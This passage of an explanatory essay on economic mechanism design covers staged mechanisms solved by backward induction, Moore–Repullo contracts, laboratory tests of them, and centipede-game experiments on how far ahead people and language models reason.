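# Whether backward-induction mechanisms still work with boundedly rational people and learned AI agents

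## Mechanisms played in stages, and reasoning from the end

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies which rules would bring about a desired result. A mechanism is a set of rules that determines who may make which moves and what follows from each combination of moves. Auctions, voting procedures and contracts are mechanisms. The designer's target is a social choice function, which assigns the right outcome to every possible state of the world. A mechanism implements the function if players who pursue their own ends reach the right outcome in every state.

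Some mechanisms run in stages and secure honest reports through the threat that a lie would set off further moves, leaving the liar worse off. If every player reasons from the last move back to the first, nobody lies and nobody has to carry out the threat. The theory of these mechanisms is well developed, but it doesn't establish how well they work with people who think only a few moves ahead, or with AI agents that learned to play by trial and error.

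Eric Maskin, who shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for his part in the theory, used a small example in his prize lecture. In Maskin (2007), *Mechanism Design*, an energy authority must choose one source of power for two consumers, Alice and Bob. Their rankings depend on the state of the world, best at the top:

| Alice, state 1 | Alice, state 2 | Bob, either state |
|---|---|---|
| gas | gas | nuclear |
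| oil | oil | oil |
| coal | nuclear | coal |
| nuclear | coal | gas |

The authority wants oil in state 1 and nuclear power in state 2. The states differ only in how Alice ranks coal against nuclear power. Alice and Bob know which state they are in, but the authority does not.

### Facts that both sides know and no court can check

The same difficulty arises in private contracts, where no authority is involved. *Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Moore and Repullo, 1988) describes two firms, one of which supplies the other. Both firms can see input prices, productivity and the state of demand, but a judge cannot, so the firms gain nothing by writing "this price if demand is high" into their contract. Economists call such facts observable but not verifiable. But a judge can establish whether a firm made a move that the contract requires, such as sending a letter or casting a vote. The firms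 can therefore write a contract about the moves of a game, and choose the game so that how they play it depends on the facts.

Maskin and Moore (1999), in *Implementation and Renegotiation*, point out that if outsiders could verify the state, there would be no problem, because the contract could prescribe the right outcome for each state. They assume instead that the state is common knowledge among the players, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

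### What a one-shot mechanism cannot do

In a one-shot mechanism, all players move at once. The usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Suppose the authority asked Alice and Bob for the state, supplied oil if both said "state 1" and nuclear power if both said "state 2", and cut off both if they disagreed. Two honest reports form a Nash equilibrium, since a lone liar ends up without power, but so do two matching lies. Moore and Repullo raise this objection to unanimity schemes generally, and it has some force here because in state 2 Alice would much prefer the false report, which brings her oil. Implementation theory therefore requires every equilibrium, not just the honest one, to produce the target outcome.

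Maskin proved in 1977 that a social choice function *f* can pass this test in Nash equilibrium only if it satisfies a condition now called Maskin monotonicity. Suppose outcome *a* is the target in state θ. If *a* does not fall against any alternative in any player's ranking when the state changes to θ′, then *a* must remain the target. Formally, let *u*ᵢ be player *i*'s payoff. If *f*(θ) = *a*, and *u*ᵢ(*a*, θ) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*b*, θ) implies *u*ᵢ(*a*, θ′) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*b*, θ′) for every player *i* and every alternative *b*, then *f*(θ′) = *a*.

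The energy authority's target violates the condition because it changes from oil to nuclear power between state 1 and state 2, even though oil doesn't fall in anyone's ranking. Maskin gives a short proof that no one-shot mechanism can achieve this target. If one could, it would have an equilibrium in state 1 that yields oil. Suppose Alice and Bob use the same strategies in state 2. Bob's ranking hasn't changed, so he still has no reason to switch. Alice would switch only to get gas, the one option she prefers to oil. But she also preferred gas in state 1, so if switching could get her gas, she would have switched then. The strategies are therefore still an equilibrium in state 2, and they still yield oil instead of nuclear power.

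With three or more players, monotonicity is also nearly sufficient. The only other condition is "no veto power", which requires an outcome to be a target if all players but one put it at the top.

Moore and Repullo argue that even ordinary targets can violate monotonicity once they cover who pays. Suppose every household in a town values a bridge at 1, and the bridge costs less than their combined value. The bridge is worth building, and it is still worth building if one household's value rises to 100, so the decision to build is consistent with monotonicity. But monotonicity rules out charging that household more after its value rises, so any scheme that ties contributions to willingness to pay violates it.

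### A three-move game, solved from the end

Now Alice and Bob move in turn. The order of moves follows an example by Moore and Repullo in which two traders exchange goods. The outcomes are those of the energy problem, with a small fee added.

1. Alice announces a state. If she says "state 2", the authority supplies nuclear power and the game ends. If she says "state 1", Bob moves.
2. Bob agrees or challenges. If he agrees, the authority supplies oil and the game ends.
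3. If Bob challenges, Alice pays the fee and chooses between coal and nuclear power.

A drawing of these moves, with a branch for every choice and an outcome at the end of every branch, is a game tree. Let each player's ranking be worth 8, 6, 4 and 2 points from top to bottom, and let the fee cost Alice 1 point. The four possible endings then have these payoffs, Alice's before Bob's:

| Ending | State 1 | State 2 |
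|---|---|---|
| Alice says "state 2": nuclear | 2, 8 | 4, 8 |
| Bob agrees: oil | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Bob challenges, Alice picks coal | 3, 4 | 1, 4 |
| Bob challenges, Alice picks nuclear | 1, 8 | 3, 8 |

Backward induction means finding the best move at the last stage, then using that to find the best move at the stage before it, and so on back to the start. In state 2, Alice would pick nuclear power at the third move because it gives her 3 points rather than 1. Bob can work this out, so he would challenge, which gives him 8 points, rather than agree, which gives him 6. Alice can foresee this, so she expects 3 points from announcing "state 1" and 4 from announcing "state 2". She therefore tells the truth, and the authority supplies nuclear power. In state 1, Alice would pick coal at the third move, so Bob would get 4 points from a challenge and 6 from agreeing. He agrees, and Alice can safely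 announce "state 1". The authority gets the outcome it wants in both states, although it learns the state only from Alice's announcement.

The strategies just found form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that every player's plan is best from every point of the game onward, including "off-path" points, which play never reaches. Alice's third move is off-path in both states, and Bob's challenge is off-path in state 2. But the whole argument for honesty in state 2 depends on what would happen at those points.

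Under Nash equilibrium, the wrong outcome is also possible. Suppose that in state 2 Alice announces "state 1" and plans to pick coal if Bob challenges, and that Bob agrees. Neither gains by changing plans alone. Given Alice's plan, Bob would lose 2 points by challenging, and Alice already has the oil she wanted. These plans are therefore a Nash equilibrium. They are also the plans that the two players rightly follow in state 1, so they are an instance of the carried-over equilibrium in Maskin's proof. Subgame perfection rules them out in state 2 because Alice would not pick coal if Bob did challenge.

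The change in Alice's preferences lies below oil in her ranking, where no one-shot mechanism can use it. The fee would not help there, since it only makes alternatives to oil worse. Stages lift this limit because a challenge puts Alice at a point where oil is no longer available and she must choose between the two options whose order has changed. Moore and Repullo show that every social choice function that staged mechanisms can implement has a chain of outcomes leading to such a choice. The chain starts from the target outcome, runs through outcomes that some player likes no better than the one before, and ends at a pair that some player ranks differently in the two states. In the energy problem, it runs from oil to coal to nuclear power.

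The requirement is weak when there is a divisible private good such as money. Moore and Repullo find that three-stage mechanisms can then implement any social choice function for three or more players, and for two players if the rules allow enough of the good to be wasted. But if each player ranks all outcomes the same way in two states, no mechanism can distinguish those states, as Maskin and Sjöström (2002) note in *Implementation Theory*. Moore and Repullo acknowledge that the mechanisms in their general proof, in which players move simultaneously at each stage, have "unconvincingly rich" strategy sets, and they offer them to show what is possible. The simple sequential games come from particular applications.

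Ordinary voting shows the same contrast between one-shot and staged play. Kirneva and Nuñez (2023), in *Legitimacy of collective decisions*, observe that when a committee votes simultaneously between two options, a unanimous vote for the option most members dislike is a Nash equilibrium, because no single member can change the result. If members vote one after another, each anticipating the later votes, the majority's option wins. Kirneva and Nuñez acknowledge that few people expect such a unanimous vote in practice, so voting in stages solves a problem that may be mostly theoretical. The bad equilibrium is a real risk in the energy problem because it suits Alice.

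Players may also undo a threat by agreement. Maskin and Moore stress that mechanisms often deter deviations with outcomes that are bad for everybody, and that players facing such an outcome have good reason to renegotiate. In state 2, Alice and Bob both prefer oil to coal. If they could always replace coal with oil afterwards, Alice would pick coal at the third move and end up with 5 points instead of 3. Bob would get oil whether he challenged or not, and Alice would lie. Subgame perfection does not prevent this, because renegotiation changes the outcome of the last move.

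### Four ways of failing to reason backward

Backward induction in state 2 of this game requires Alice to choose sensibly at the third move, Bob to expect her to, and Alice to expect Bob to expect it. For longer games, theorists usually assume common knowledge of rationality, which covers any number of such layers. When play departs from the prediction, people tend to say that the players failed to reason backward, which can mean four different things.

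One is failing to look far enough ahead. If Alice looks no further than Bob's reply, she sees 6 points for lying if he agrees and 4 for telling the truth, so she risks the lie. If Bob treats Alice's last choice as a coin toss instead of thinking it through, he values a challenge at 6 points, the same as agreeing.

Doubt about the other player is a different failing, and may not be a failing at all. Bob may see that nuclear power is Alice's better choice at the third move and still be unsure that she will choose it. If the points measure strength of preference, he should challenge only if he thinks the chance that she will is above one half. Alice should tell the truth only if she thinks the chance that Bob would challenge a lie is above two thirds. A lie can therefore succeed even when both players reason very well.

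Or the players may want something the payoff table leaves out. Suppose Alice resents the challenge and picks coal to spite Bob, even though she loses 2 points and he loses 4. If Bob foresees this and keeps quiet, he has reasoned backward correctly, and the mistake is in the designer's table, which omits Alice's spite.

The last possibility is that players learn from repeated play instead of reasoning about the tree, so they know only the branches they have visited. Suppose Bob challenged a few times early on, Alice happened to pick coal by mistake, and he gave up challenging. Play then never reaches the third move again, so nothing corrects his belief about that move or Alice's plan to pick coal, which does her no harm as long as Bob agrees. This is a self-confirming equilibrium, a stable pattern in which players' beliefs fit everything they observe but may be wrong about the rest. Maskin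 and Sjöström cite work by Cabrales and Ponti in which evolutionary adjustment leads to the wrong Nash equilibrium in mechanisms that depend on players discarding weakly dominated strategies (those that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse). In the mechanism Cabrales and Ponti analysed, however, players who kept switching to their best reply did reach the right equilibrium.

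All four can look the same to an observer, who sees Alice lie, Bob agree, and the authority supply oil in state 2. They need different remedies, because a clearer explanation of the rules may help a short-sighted player but will do little for a resentful one.

*The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2017) reports a laboratory test of the Moore–Repullo mechanism, a staged scheme of report, challenge and counter-offer. The mechanism failed to produce truthful reports in a substantial number of cases, even when participants had perfect information about the value of the good. Players in such a mechanism tell the truth because of a threat that nobody carries out if all goes well. The question is what makes players, whether people or trained AI agents, believe that threat, and what remains of the mechanism's guarantee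 when they do not.

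## How a challenge and a counter-offer make a buyer tell the truth

The game that Aghion and colleagues took into the laboratory has the same three moves as the energy game, with a buyer in Alice's place and a seller in Bob's. They based the setting on work by Oliver Hart and John Moore. The seller has a good that only this buyer can use. It will turn out to be worth either 70 or 20 to her, and the seller's payoff is simply the money he receives. Before they learn the value, both would like to fix the price at half of it, because trade then always pays and they share the gain equally. Because the value is observable but not verifiable, the contract attaches prices to what the buyer announces:

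1. The buyer announces "high" or "low".
2. The seller accepts the announcement or challenges it. If he accepts, the buyer pays 35 after "high" or 10 after "low", and the game ends.
3. If he challenges, the buyer pays a fine of 25 to a third party and receives a counter-offer. She may buy the good for 75 if she announced "high", or for 25 if she announced "low". If she takes the counter-offer, the seller gets that price and the fine as well. If she refuses, the seller also pays 25 to the third party, who destroys the good.

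These rules give the following payoffs, the buyer's before the seller's:

| Ending | Good worth 70 | Good worth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| "High", no challenge | 35, 35 | −15, 35 |
| "High", challenge, buyer takes the offer of 75 | −30, 100 | −80, 100 |
| "High", challenge, buyer refuses | −25, −25 | −25, −25 |
| "Low", no challenge | 60, 10 | 10, 10 |
| "Low", challenge, buyer takes the offer of 25 | 20, 50 | −30, 50 |
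| "Low", challenge, buyer refuses | −25, −25 | −25, −25 |

The buyer is tempted to call a valuable good "low" because she would earn 60 points if the lie went undetected. The counter-offer removes that temptation. At a price of 25, she would gain by buying a good worth 70 but lose by buying one worth 20, so her answer shows which of the two she has.

### Solving the game from the last stage

Suppose the good is worth 70, the buyer has said "low" and the seller has challenged. She takes the counter-offer because it leaves her with 70 − 25 − 25 = 20 points, while refusing would leave her with −25. The seller can predict this, so he challenges and earns 50 points instead of the 10 he would get by staying silent. The buyer therefore expects 20 points from lying. If she says "high" instead and the seller challenges, she will refuse to pay 75 for something worth 70, and the seller will lose 25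 points when he could have had 35. He therefore doesn't challenge an honest "high", and she earns 35 points, which is more than the 20 she expects from lying.

If the good is worth 20, the buyer can honestly announce "low" just as safely. She would refuse to pay 25, so a challenge would make the seller lose 25 points instead of earning him 10. If she announced "high", she would pay 35, which is more than the good is worth to her.

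Aghion and colleagues sum up what the payoffs must satisfy in three conditions. Under the counter-offer condition, the buyer prefers to take the offer after a false "low" and to refuse it after any other announcement. Under the appropriate-challenge condition, the seller prefers to challenge a false "low" and nothing else. Under the truth-telling condition, the buyer prefers the honest announcement, given how the later stages will go. All three hold here, by very different margins:

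| Condition | Situation | Right move | Its payoff | Payoff of the other move | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-offer | "low", worth 70 | take | 20 | −25 | 45 |
| Counter-offer | "low", worth 20 | refuse | −25 | −30 | 5 |
| Counter-offer | "high", worth 70 | refuse | −25 | −30 | 5 |
| Counter-offer | "high", worth 20 | refuse | −25 | −80 | 55 |
| Appropriate challenge | "low", worth 70 | challenge | 50 | 10 | 40 |
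| Appropriate challenge | "low", worth 20 | accept | 10 | −25 | 35 |
| Appropriate challenge | "high", either value | accept | 35 | −25 | 60 |
| Truth-telling | worth 70 | "high" | 35 | 20 | 15 |
| Truth-telling | worth 20 | "low" | 10 | −15 | 25 |

Both 5-point margins arise when the seller challenges an honest buyer. After a truthful "high", her last choice is between −30 and −25. If she mistakenly chooses −30, she loses only 5 points, but the seller gets 100 points instead of −25. A seller who thinks this mistake is more than 48 per cent likely should therefore expect to gain by challenging an honest buyer. Raising the counter-offer does not necessarily solve this. At a price of 100, the buyer would lose 30 points by making the mistake, but the seller would get 125, so he would need to think the mistake only 40 per cent likely.

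The counter-offer after "low" involves a similar compromise. Any price between 20 and 70 would separate the two kinds of buyer. Aghion and colleagues chose a price near the bottom of that range because they wanted even a resentful liar to take the offer, but this leaves the honest buyer with only a thin margin.

The buyer pays the fine before she answers the counter-offer and doesn't get it back whichever answer she gives, so it doesn't affect that choice. A designer can therefore raise the fine until lying leaves her worse off than telling the truth. If *F* is the fine, a buyer who lies about a good worth 70 ends up with 70 − 25 − *F*. She would get 35 by telling the truth, so lying leaves her worse off whenever *F* is above 10. The actual fine is 25, which gives a truth-telling margin of 15 points.

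### From one buyer to almost any target

Moore and Repullo give a general version of this game for players who can pay one another in money. Let player 1's payoff be *u*(*d*, θ) − *t*, where *d* is the decision, *t* is what player 1 pays, and θ stands for player 1's preferences. Player 1 announces some θ. Player 2 either agrees or names a different φ. After a challenge, player 1 pays a large sum Δ and chooses between two packages, (*x*, *t*ₓ) and (*y*, *t*ᵧ), which the designer has picked in advance so that

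*u*(*x*, θ) − *t*ₓ > *u*(*y*, θ) − *t*ᵧ and *u*(*x*, φ) − *t*ₓ < *u*(*y*, φ) − *t*ᵧ.

A player whose true preferences are θ takes the first package, and one whose true preferences are φ takes the second. If player 1 takes the second, the challenge was justified and player 2 collects Δ; otherwise player 2 pays Δ. The players then swap roles so that player 2 reveals their preferences too. In the buyer's case, the first package is no trade and the second is buying the good at 25.

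This version works for any decision and any division of the cost, as long as payoffs are bounded and Δ is large enough to outweigh the bound. With more than two players, it is enough for each player's preferences to be known to one other person. A third player can receive the money from a false challenge, so none of it leaves the group.

The general theorem of 1988, that three stages are enough for almost any target, holds in what Moore and Repullo call economic environments. They assume a divisible private good, such as money, which the rules can redistribute freely and of which everyone wants more. They also make four assumptions about outcomes:

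- The target always leaves every player with some of the good.
- For every target outcome there is an efficient outcome that at least one player likes no better. (An outcome is efficient if no change would help someone without hurting someone else.)
- Between any two states, at least one player reverses the ranking of some pair of outcomes.
- Every player has a favourite outcome in every state.

Moore and Repullo consider the second of these perhaps the strongest, but none of them unreasonable. For two players, they add an outcome that is bad for both, and the refused counter-offer is one such outcome.

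The mechanism in the proof is demanding to play. Each player announces a state, an outcome and a whole number. If all agree on the state and the outcome, they get that outcome. If one player dissents, the game may continue to further stages that test the dissent. In any other case, whoever named the highest number picks the outcome. No equilibrium can fall in this last case, because some player could always have done better by naming a higher number.

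Another weakness appears when the target allows several outcomes in the same state. Ogaku (2025) points out in *Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu* that the players must then agree on which acceptable outcome to announce, and the general mechanism doesn't prevent them from failing to coordinate. Ogaku extends a newer scheme by Echenique and Núñez that avoids simultaneous announcements. The players take turns posting price lists for the possible outcomes, and the last mover chooses an outcome and pays or receives the posted prices.

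### An argument against incomplete contracts

The theorem caused trouble for the theory of incomplete contracts, which since the work of Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart in 1986 has started from the fact that real contracts leave many matters open. If a firm invests in a relationship and the contract doesn't protect its return, its partner can later demand better terms, which economists call the hold-up problem. In this theory, owning the assets gives a firm some protection, which helps explain why some firms merge with their suppliers and others merely buy from them. Economists usually explain the gaps in contracts by saying that nobody can foresee every contingency or that writing them all down would be too expensive.

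Maskin and Tirole (1999) dispute that explanation in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*. In their simple example, a buyer will need one particular good, worth *v* to her, but nobody can say beforehand which good it will be. Under the contract, the seller describes a good when the time comes, and the buyer either accepts it and pays *v* or rejects it and pays nothing. The seller gains nothing by describing the wrong good. The parties therefore need to foresee only the payoff and can fill in the physical details later.

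Maskin and Tirole argue that this holds much more widely. Models of incomplete contracts assume that the parties choose their investments based on what they expect to earn later, so the parties must be able to form beliefs about their future payoffs, even if they can't describe the events that will produce them. They can therefore write a contract about payoffs and use a staged mechanism to settle the rest. One party announces which actions are now possible and what each is worth to both sides, and the other may challenge the announcement.

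Suppose the first party claims that some action is worth 50 to it. The second party can challenge this as too low by offering a choice between the action and, say, 55 in cash. Before choosing, the first party must pay the challenger a large penalty. If it then picks the action, the action must be worth more than 55 to it, and the challenge succeeds. If the challenge fails, the challenger must pay twice the penalty to a third party. Maskin and Tirole also add two opening moves, so that in equilibrium one party proposes a single action, the other accepts it, and the announcements and penalties are never used.

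According to Maskin and Tirole's "irrelevance theorem", parties who cannot describe future states are no worse off for it, provided that they can commit not to renegotiate and that the best contract is "welfare-neutral". A welfare-neutral contract gives the players the same payoffs in any two states that differ only in features nobody cares about. The welfare-neutrality condition excludes some real cases. Maskin and Tirole imagine a worker whose widgets come out blue if he works and red if he shirks. Paying him for blue widgets would reward effort without exposing him to risk. But colour affects nobody's payoff, so no mechanism can get the parties to reveal it afterwards, and the contract has to mention it from the start. Maskin and Tirole maintain that virtually all the incomplete-contract models they know of meet the theorem's conditions.

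They objected that the theory assumed people were rational enough to make the costs of writing contracts irrelevant. They did not claim that these costs are unimportant in practice. Hart and Moore replied in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) with a model meant to give the theory a rigorous basis.

Much of the dispute concerned renegotiation. Maskin and Tirole held that fully rational parties should be able to bind themselves not to renegotiate, and that even if they can't, the result survives in the usual models when the parties are at least slightly averse to risk. Moore, who was writing a paper on renegotiation with Maskin at the time, disagreed with the first claim, and the two record their disagreement in a footnote to that paper.

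In the more recent *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-Up Problem?*, Holden and Malani observe that the mechanisms of contract theory need a commitment that is hard to achieve with ordinary contracts. They argue that a blockchain and a smart contract could together hold the parties to the original rules. A blockchain is a shared public record of transactions that is very hard to reverse, and a smart contract is a contract written as a computer script. Courts might object, but Holden and Malani think the advance consent of sophisticated parties may persuade them.

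*A Solomonic Solution to Ownership Disputes* (Gans and Holden, 2022) proposes a subgame-perfect mechanism for cases in which two parties claim the same thing. It applies the mechanism to front-running, in which someone sees a pending blockchain transaction and gets a competing one in first. Separately, Gans and Holden (2022) study how the computers that maintain a blockchain agree on its contents, and construct mechanisms whose only subgame-perfect equilibrium has those computers propose truthful records. Automatic enforcement deals with renegotiation, but it gives the buyer no further reason to expect a sensible reply from the seller.

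### Five premises

Moore and Repullo found it "rather compelling" that players who take turns will play the subgame-perfect equilibrium. If the rules are enforceable, the argument for this prediction depends on five premises.

1. **The last mover takes the better payoff.** The buyer takes the counter-offer after a false "low" and refuses it otherwise, even when the difference is only 5 points.

2. **The challenger expects this.** In every row of the payoff table, the seller earns the same whether the good is worth 70 or 20. The true value matters to him only because it changes what the buyer will do last. If he maximises his expected earnings, he should challenge a "low" only when he thinks the chance that she will take the offer is above 47 per cent. Without the fine as a reward, he would need 70 per cent.

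3. **The first mover expects both.** Suppose a buyer with a good worth 70 thinks that the seller will challenge a "low" with probability *b* and a truthful "high" with probability *a*. Lying then earns her 60 − 40*b* on average and honesty earns her 35 − 60*a*, so honesty pays only if *b* is greater than 5/8 + 3*a*/2. Even if she is certain that the seller would challenge a lie, she does better to lie once she puts the risk of a challenge to the truth above one in four. Aghion and colleagues traced most of the lies in their experiment to this kind of fear when both sides knew the value for certain.

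4. **The facts are common knowledge.** If they are not, an honest buyer who believes her good is worth 20 might take a challenge as a sign that the seller has seen something better, and buy at 25. Aghion and colleagues show that fully truthful play stops being an equilibrium once both sides' information is slightly unreliable.

5. **Players care only about their own payoff.** A buyer caught in a lie can cost the seller 75 points by refusing the counter-offer, at a price of 45 points to herself. If she is angry enough to do it, the seller loses by making a justified challenge, and a seller who foresees her anger will let the lie stand.

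## How many steps backward people reason

The buyer's game requires players to think at most two moves ahead, while other mechanisms require ten or twenty. To measure how many moves ahead people think, economists have mostly used the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981.

### A growing pile of money

Two players take turns. On each turn, a player can take the larger part of a pile of money, which ends the game, or pass, which makes the pile grow. McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, ran a version with four moves. The first player can take 40 cents and leave 10 for the other. Each pass doubles both amounts and gives the other player the choice, so the second player can take 80 cents, then the first $1.60, then the second $3.20. If both players always pass, the first gets $6.40 and the second $1.60.

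At the last move, the second player does better to take $3.20 than to pass and get $1.60. That would leave the first player with 80 cents, so she does better to take $1.60 one move earlier. The same argument applies at each earlier move, so the first player should take the 40 cents at the start.

Hardly anyone played this way. *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), an account of the work in Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science*, reports that only one of 138 subjects took the money at every opportunity, while nine never took it, even at the last move. First movers took the money at once in 7 per cent of the four-move games, 1 per cent of the six-move games and 15 per cent of games with higher payoffs, according to EconPort, an online library of experimental economics. Later games in a session tended to end sooner. *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey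 Centipede Game Experiment*, a 2015 replication, found that play unravelled towards the equilibrium somewhat faster.

Passing can be a reasonable choice. If the first player passes, she ends up with 20 cents if the second player takes, and she can have $1.60 if he passes. She therefore gains on average by passing if she thinks the chance that he will pass is above one in seven. McKelvey and Palfrey proposed that a few players are altruists who like to see both sides do well. Selfish players who know this also have reason to pass for a while, then take once the pile is large.

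Mark Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey tested the altruism explanation in a follow-up with a pile of fixed size. The two shares started equal, and each pass moved a quarter of the smaller share to the larger. An altruist should stop at once, because the first split is the fairest and passing adds nothing to the total. Engineering & Science reports that over half of these games still went beyond the first move, although all ended early. Altruism therefore can't explain all the passing.

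### The dispute over chess players

Chess players practise thinking ahead, so they should be the most likely to solve the centipede game. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field Centipedes*, found that 69 per cent of highly ranked chess players stopped at the first move, as did every Grandmaster. In their laboratory sessions, students came closer to the equilibrium when they faced chess players. An earlier version of the paper reports a tenfold rise in immediate stopping. The students presumably hadn't become better at reasoning backward, so their expectations about their opponents must explain much of the change.

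Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, repeated the field experiment with 206 players at two American tournaments and got nearly the opposite result. Their game had six moves. Stopping at the first move paid $4 to the first player and $1 to the second, while passing at every move paid them $256 and $64. Only 3.9 per cent of first movers stopped at once, and none of the 16 Grandmasters among them did. Of those who reached the last move, 37 per cent passed, knowingly giving up $64. The last move requires no foresight, so something other than short-sightedness must explain why they passed. One Grandmaster told the experimenters that he regarded his unseen opponent as a friend he could trust.

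The same pairs of expert chess players also played a counting game called Race to 100. The players take turns adding a number to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins $10. The loser gets nothing, so kindness and trust hardly matter. If the players may add 1 to 9, the second player can always win by bringing the total to 10, 20, 30 and so on. In 57.3 per cent of these games, one of the players reached 10 and made no mistake from there. If they may add 1 to 10, the first player can always win by starting with 1 and then bringing the total to 12, 23, 34 and so on. That pattern is harder to spot, and only 12.6 per cent of first movers started with 1 and played correctly to the end.

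Fifteen players made no mistake in either version of the race. In the centipede game, they had ten chances to stop at the first move and never did. Levitt and colleagues found no systematic relation between skill in the race and early stopping. They also found that first movers who passed earned $44.85 on average, compared with the $4 they would have earned by stopping.

Nobody has explained why two such similar experiments produced figures of 69 and 3.9 per cent. Levitt and colleagues suggest that cooperation is common among tournament players, who sometimes agree on draws or split prizes, but that doesn't explain why the other chess players stopped. The race shows that passing in the centipede game is poor evidence that someone can't reason backward. However, the race tests that ability less fully than it appears to, because a player can find the winning totals by thinking only about her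 own moves.

People also fail to use backward induction outside the laboratory and at high stakes. *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction* (Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues, 2022) documents such failures in more than 40 years of the American television show *The Price Is Right*, whose contestants play a sequential game that backward induction can solve.

### Which payoffs people look at

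Choices alone don't reveal whether a player thought about the later stages. In *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002) recorded which amounts their subjects looked at on a computer display during a three-round bargaining game. One player proposes a division of $5. If the other refuses, the sum halves and that player makes the next proposal. After a second refusal, the sum halves again and the first player makes the last proposal.

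In the third round, with $1.25 left, the first player could keep almost all of it. In the second round, with $2.50 left, her opponent would therefore have to give her $1.25 and could keep the other $1.25. So she needs to offer him only $1.25 in the first round. Subjects actually offered $2.11 on average, much closer to an equal split of $2.50 each.

People might make generous offers because they care about fairness, fear an angry refusal, or fail to work out the later rounds. To separate these explanations, Johnson and colleagues had subjects bargain with computer players that the subjects knew would play the equilibrium. Offers fell from $2.11 to $1.84, still above the equilibrium offer of $1.25. The experimenters then taught subjects backward induction, and offers to the computer players fell to $1.22. Replacing the human opponent thus removed 27 of the 86 cents above the equilibrium offer,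 and teaching removed the rest.

The look-ups also suggest limited foresight. Untrained subjects did not examine the later rounds in the order backward induction requires, or for long enough. This is stronger evidence than passing in the centipede game, since wanting to be fair is no reason to ignore the sums at stake in later rounds. Subjects learned the method quickly, but when trained subjects bargained with untrained ones, offers settled halfway between the equilibrium and $2.11.

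### Three models of imperfect foresight

Economists have fitted several models to such data. In a level-k model, a level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on. Everyone above level 0 calculates correctly but underestimates the opponent. In the closely related cognitive hierarchy model, each player expects to face a mixture of all the lower levels.

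Limited foresight is a different restriction. The player works out the next few moves properly but only roughly guesses what comes after them, for instance by treating every later choice as a coin toss.

Under quantal response, players look all the way to the end but make mistakes, and the more a mistake would cost them, the less often they make it. They also know that others make mistakes. In the usual version, the chance that a player takes the money is

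*P*(take) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(λ(*V*ₚ − *V*ₜ))),

where *V*ₚ and *V*ₜ are the expected payoffs from passing and taking. The number λ measures precision. At zero, the player tosses a coin, and as λ grows, play approaches backward induction.

The table shows how the predictions differ for the six-move game that the chess players faced. The quantal column uses λ = 0.05 per dollar, a value chosen for illustration. At that value, a player is about 2.7 times as likely to choose a move as its alternative if the move is worth $20 more.

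| Move | Player | Payoffs if taken, first player's before second's | Lowest level that takes here | Chance of taking, quantal response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | $4, $1 | 6 | 25% |
| 2 | second | $2, $8 | 5 | 25% |
| 3 | first | $16, $4 | 4 | 24% |
| 4 | second | $8, $32 | 3 | 38% |
| 5 | first | $64, $16 | 2 | 76% |
| 6 | second | $32, $128 | 1 | 96% |

At move 5, a level-1 first player thinks her opponent will toss a coin at move 6, so she values passing at $144, the average of $32 and $256, and passes. At level 2, she expects him to take at move 6, so she takes $64 rather than be left with $32. A level-3 opponent expects that and takes at move 4. Two players at level 2 therefore stop at move 5, two at level 4 stop at move 3, and only level 6 produces the equilibrium. *Bridging Level-K to Nash Equilibrium* (2022) makes the general point that early stopping requires high levels,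 especially in long games.

Limited foresight with coin tosses produces the same stopping points here. Players who can work out two moves, counting their own, stop at move 5, and players who can work out four stop at move 3. The two explanations predict different play when the first player learns that her opponent is a computer that plays perfectly. If her only error was to underestimate her opponent, she should now take at move 1. If she can work out only two moves, learning this doesn't help her, because she still can't tell what a perfect player would do. In the bargaining experiment, switching to computer players had a modest effect and teaching had a large one, which fits limited foresight better.

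Under quantal response, some games end at each move, and in this example a quarter end at the first. Games between real players also end at a range of moves, and Engineering & Science reports that the model agreed with both Caltech experiments, with and without a growing pile. With this value of λ, though, the model predicts far more early stopping and far less passing at the last move than Levitt and colleagues observed.

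Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, compared such models using six centipede games. Subjects played each game both move by move and by submitting a plan in advance that said when, if ever, they would take. Standard theory treats these as the same game, but subjects took later when they submitted plans. The cognitive hierarchy can explain this difference. A random player with three turns passes the first one half the time if he decides turn by turn, but three times in four if he picks at random among the four plans (take at the first, second or third turn, or never). More sophisticated players expect this and wait longer. A combination of the cognitive hierarchy and quantal response fit the data best. A designer who collects players' plans in advance may therefore change the result even if the incentives stay the same.

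Level-k reasoning has also become a starting point for designing mechanisms. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) found that language models' default play in the centipede game varied widely and was mostly far from that of people.

### A mechanism built from small pieces

In 1992, Dilip Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima proposed a mechanism that divides one large decision into many small ones and adds a fine. All players move at once, so the mechanism has no stages, but solving it takes a chain of reasoning much like backward induction. Jacob Glazer and Rosenthal doubted that people would follow such a chain to its end. Abreu and Matsushima replied that they expected the mechanism to do reasonably well.

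Sefton and Yavaş (1996) tested this dispute in their paper *Abreu–Matsushima Mechanisms*. In their game, two players each choose red or blue. Each player gets 480 points if both choose red, 240 if both choose blue, and nothing if their choices differ. Without a mechanism, nearly everyone chooses red, but the designer wants both players to choose blue.

With eight pieces, each player submits a list of eight colours. The lists are compared piece by piece, and each piece counts for an eighth of the original payoffs: 60 points for two reds, 30 for two blues. The player whose first red comes earlier pays a fine of 90, and both pay if their first reds are in the same place.

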